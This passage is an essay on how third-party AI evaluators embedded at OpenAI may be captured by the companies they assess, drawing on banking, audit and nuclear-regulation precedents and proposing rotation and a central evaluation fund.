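Evaluators who spend months in a company's office get to know the people whose work they judge, which can make them more deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks they supervised, and one employee told him she had seen this begin within three weeks. Short and colleagues similarly found that auditors reported fewer violations in factories they had audited before.

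An evaluator who stays at a company for a year learns where to look, but she also befriends the people she is evaluating. This makes continuous assessment harder to get right than Charnock and colleagues' recommendation suggests. One solution is for the evaluating organisation to stay but rotate its staff, as the US nuclear regulator does by limiting how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant. Rotation is harder in AI because few people have the skills and each newcomer needs time to learn the company's systems.

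Financial conflicts of interest are a smaller problem here than in most audits. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Goodfire's independence is the hardest to judge. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. A firm that turned down such an offer is clearly not desperate for OpenAI's money, but readers may still wonder how freely it would criticise a possible buyer.

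These evaluators depend on the companies for access more than for income. OpenAI chose the four organisations, approves Transluce's staff individually, and will decide how much Transluce sees next year. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their reports, whether or not they are paid. Apollo faces a further difficulty because it has worked with OpenAI to test the company's methods for preventing subversion, and may now have to judge models trained with those methods.

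Apollo and Transluce have so far been willing to complain publicly about their access. Transluce contradicted Altman's description of the access in its own announcement, and Apollo criticised its host less than a month after the agreements became public. Reporting that a company's most valuable model is unsafe would take more courage, and the pilots have not yet led to any published findings that would test whether the evaluators have it.

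In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully when researchers assigned them at random and paid them from a central fund. A similar fund for AI could choose evaluators and pay their costs, so that a company unhappy with a report could not choose a different evaluator next time. Reuters reported that a ban on evaluators working at two companies at once was under discussion. The ban would protect secrets, but it would make evaluators more dependent on a single company, because they would have nowhere else to work if that company removed them. They would also be less likely to notice that a rival had already solved the problem they were examining.
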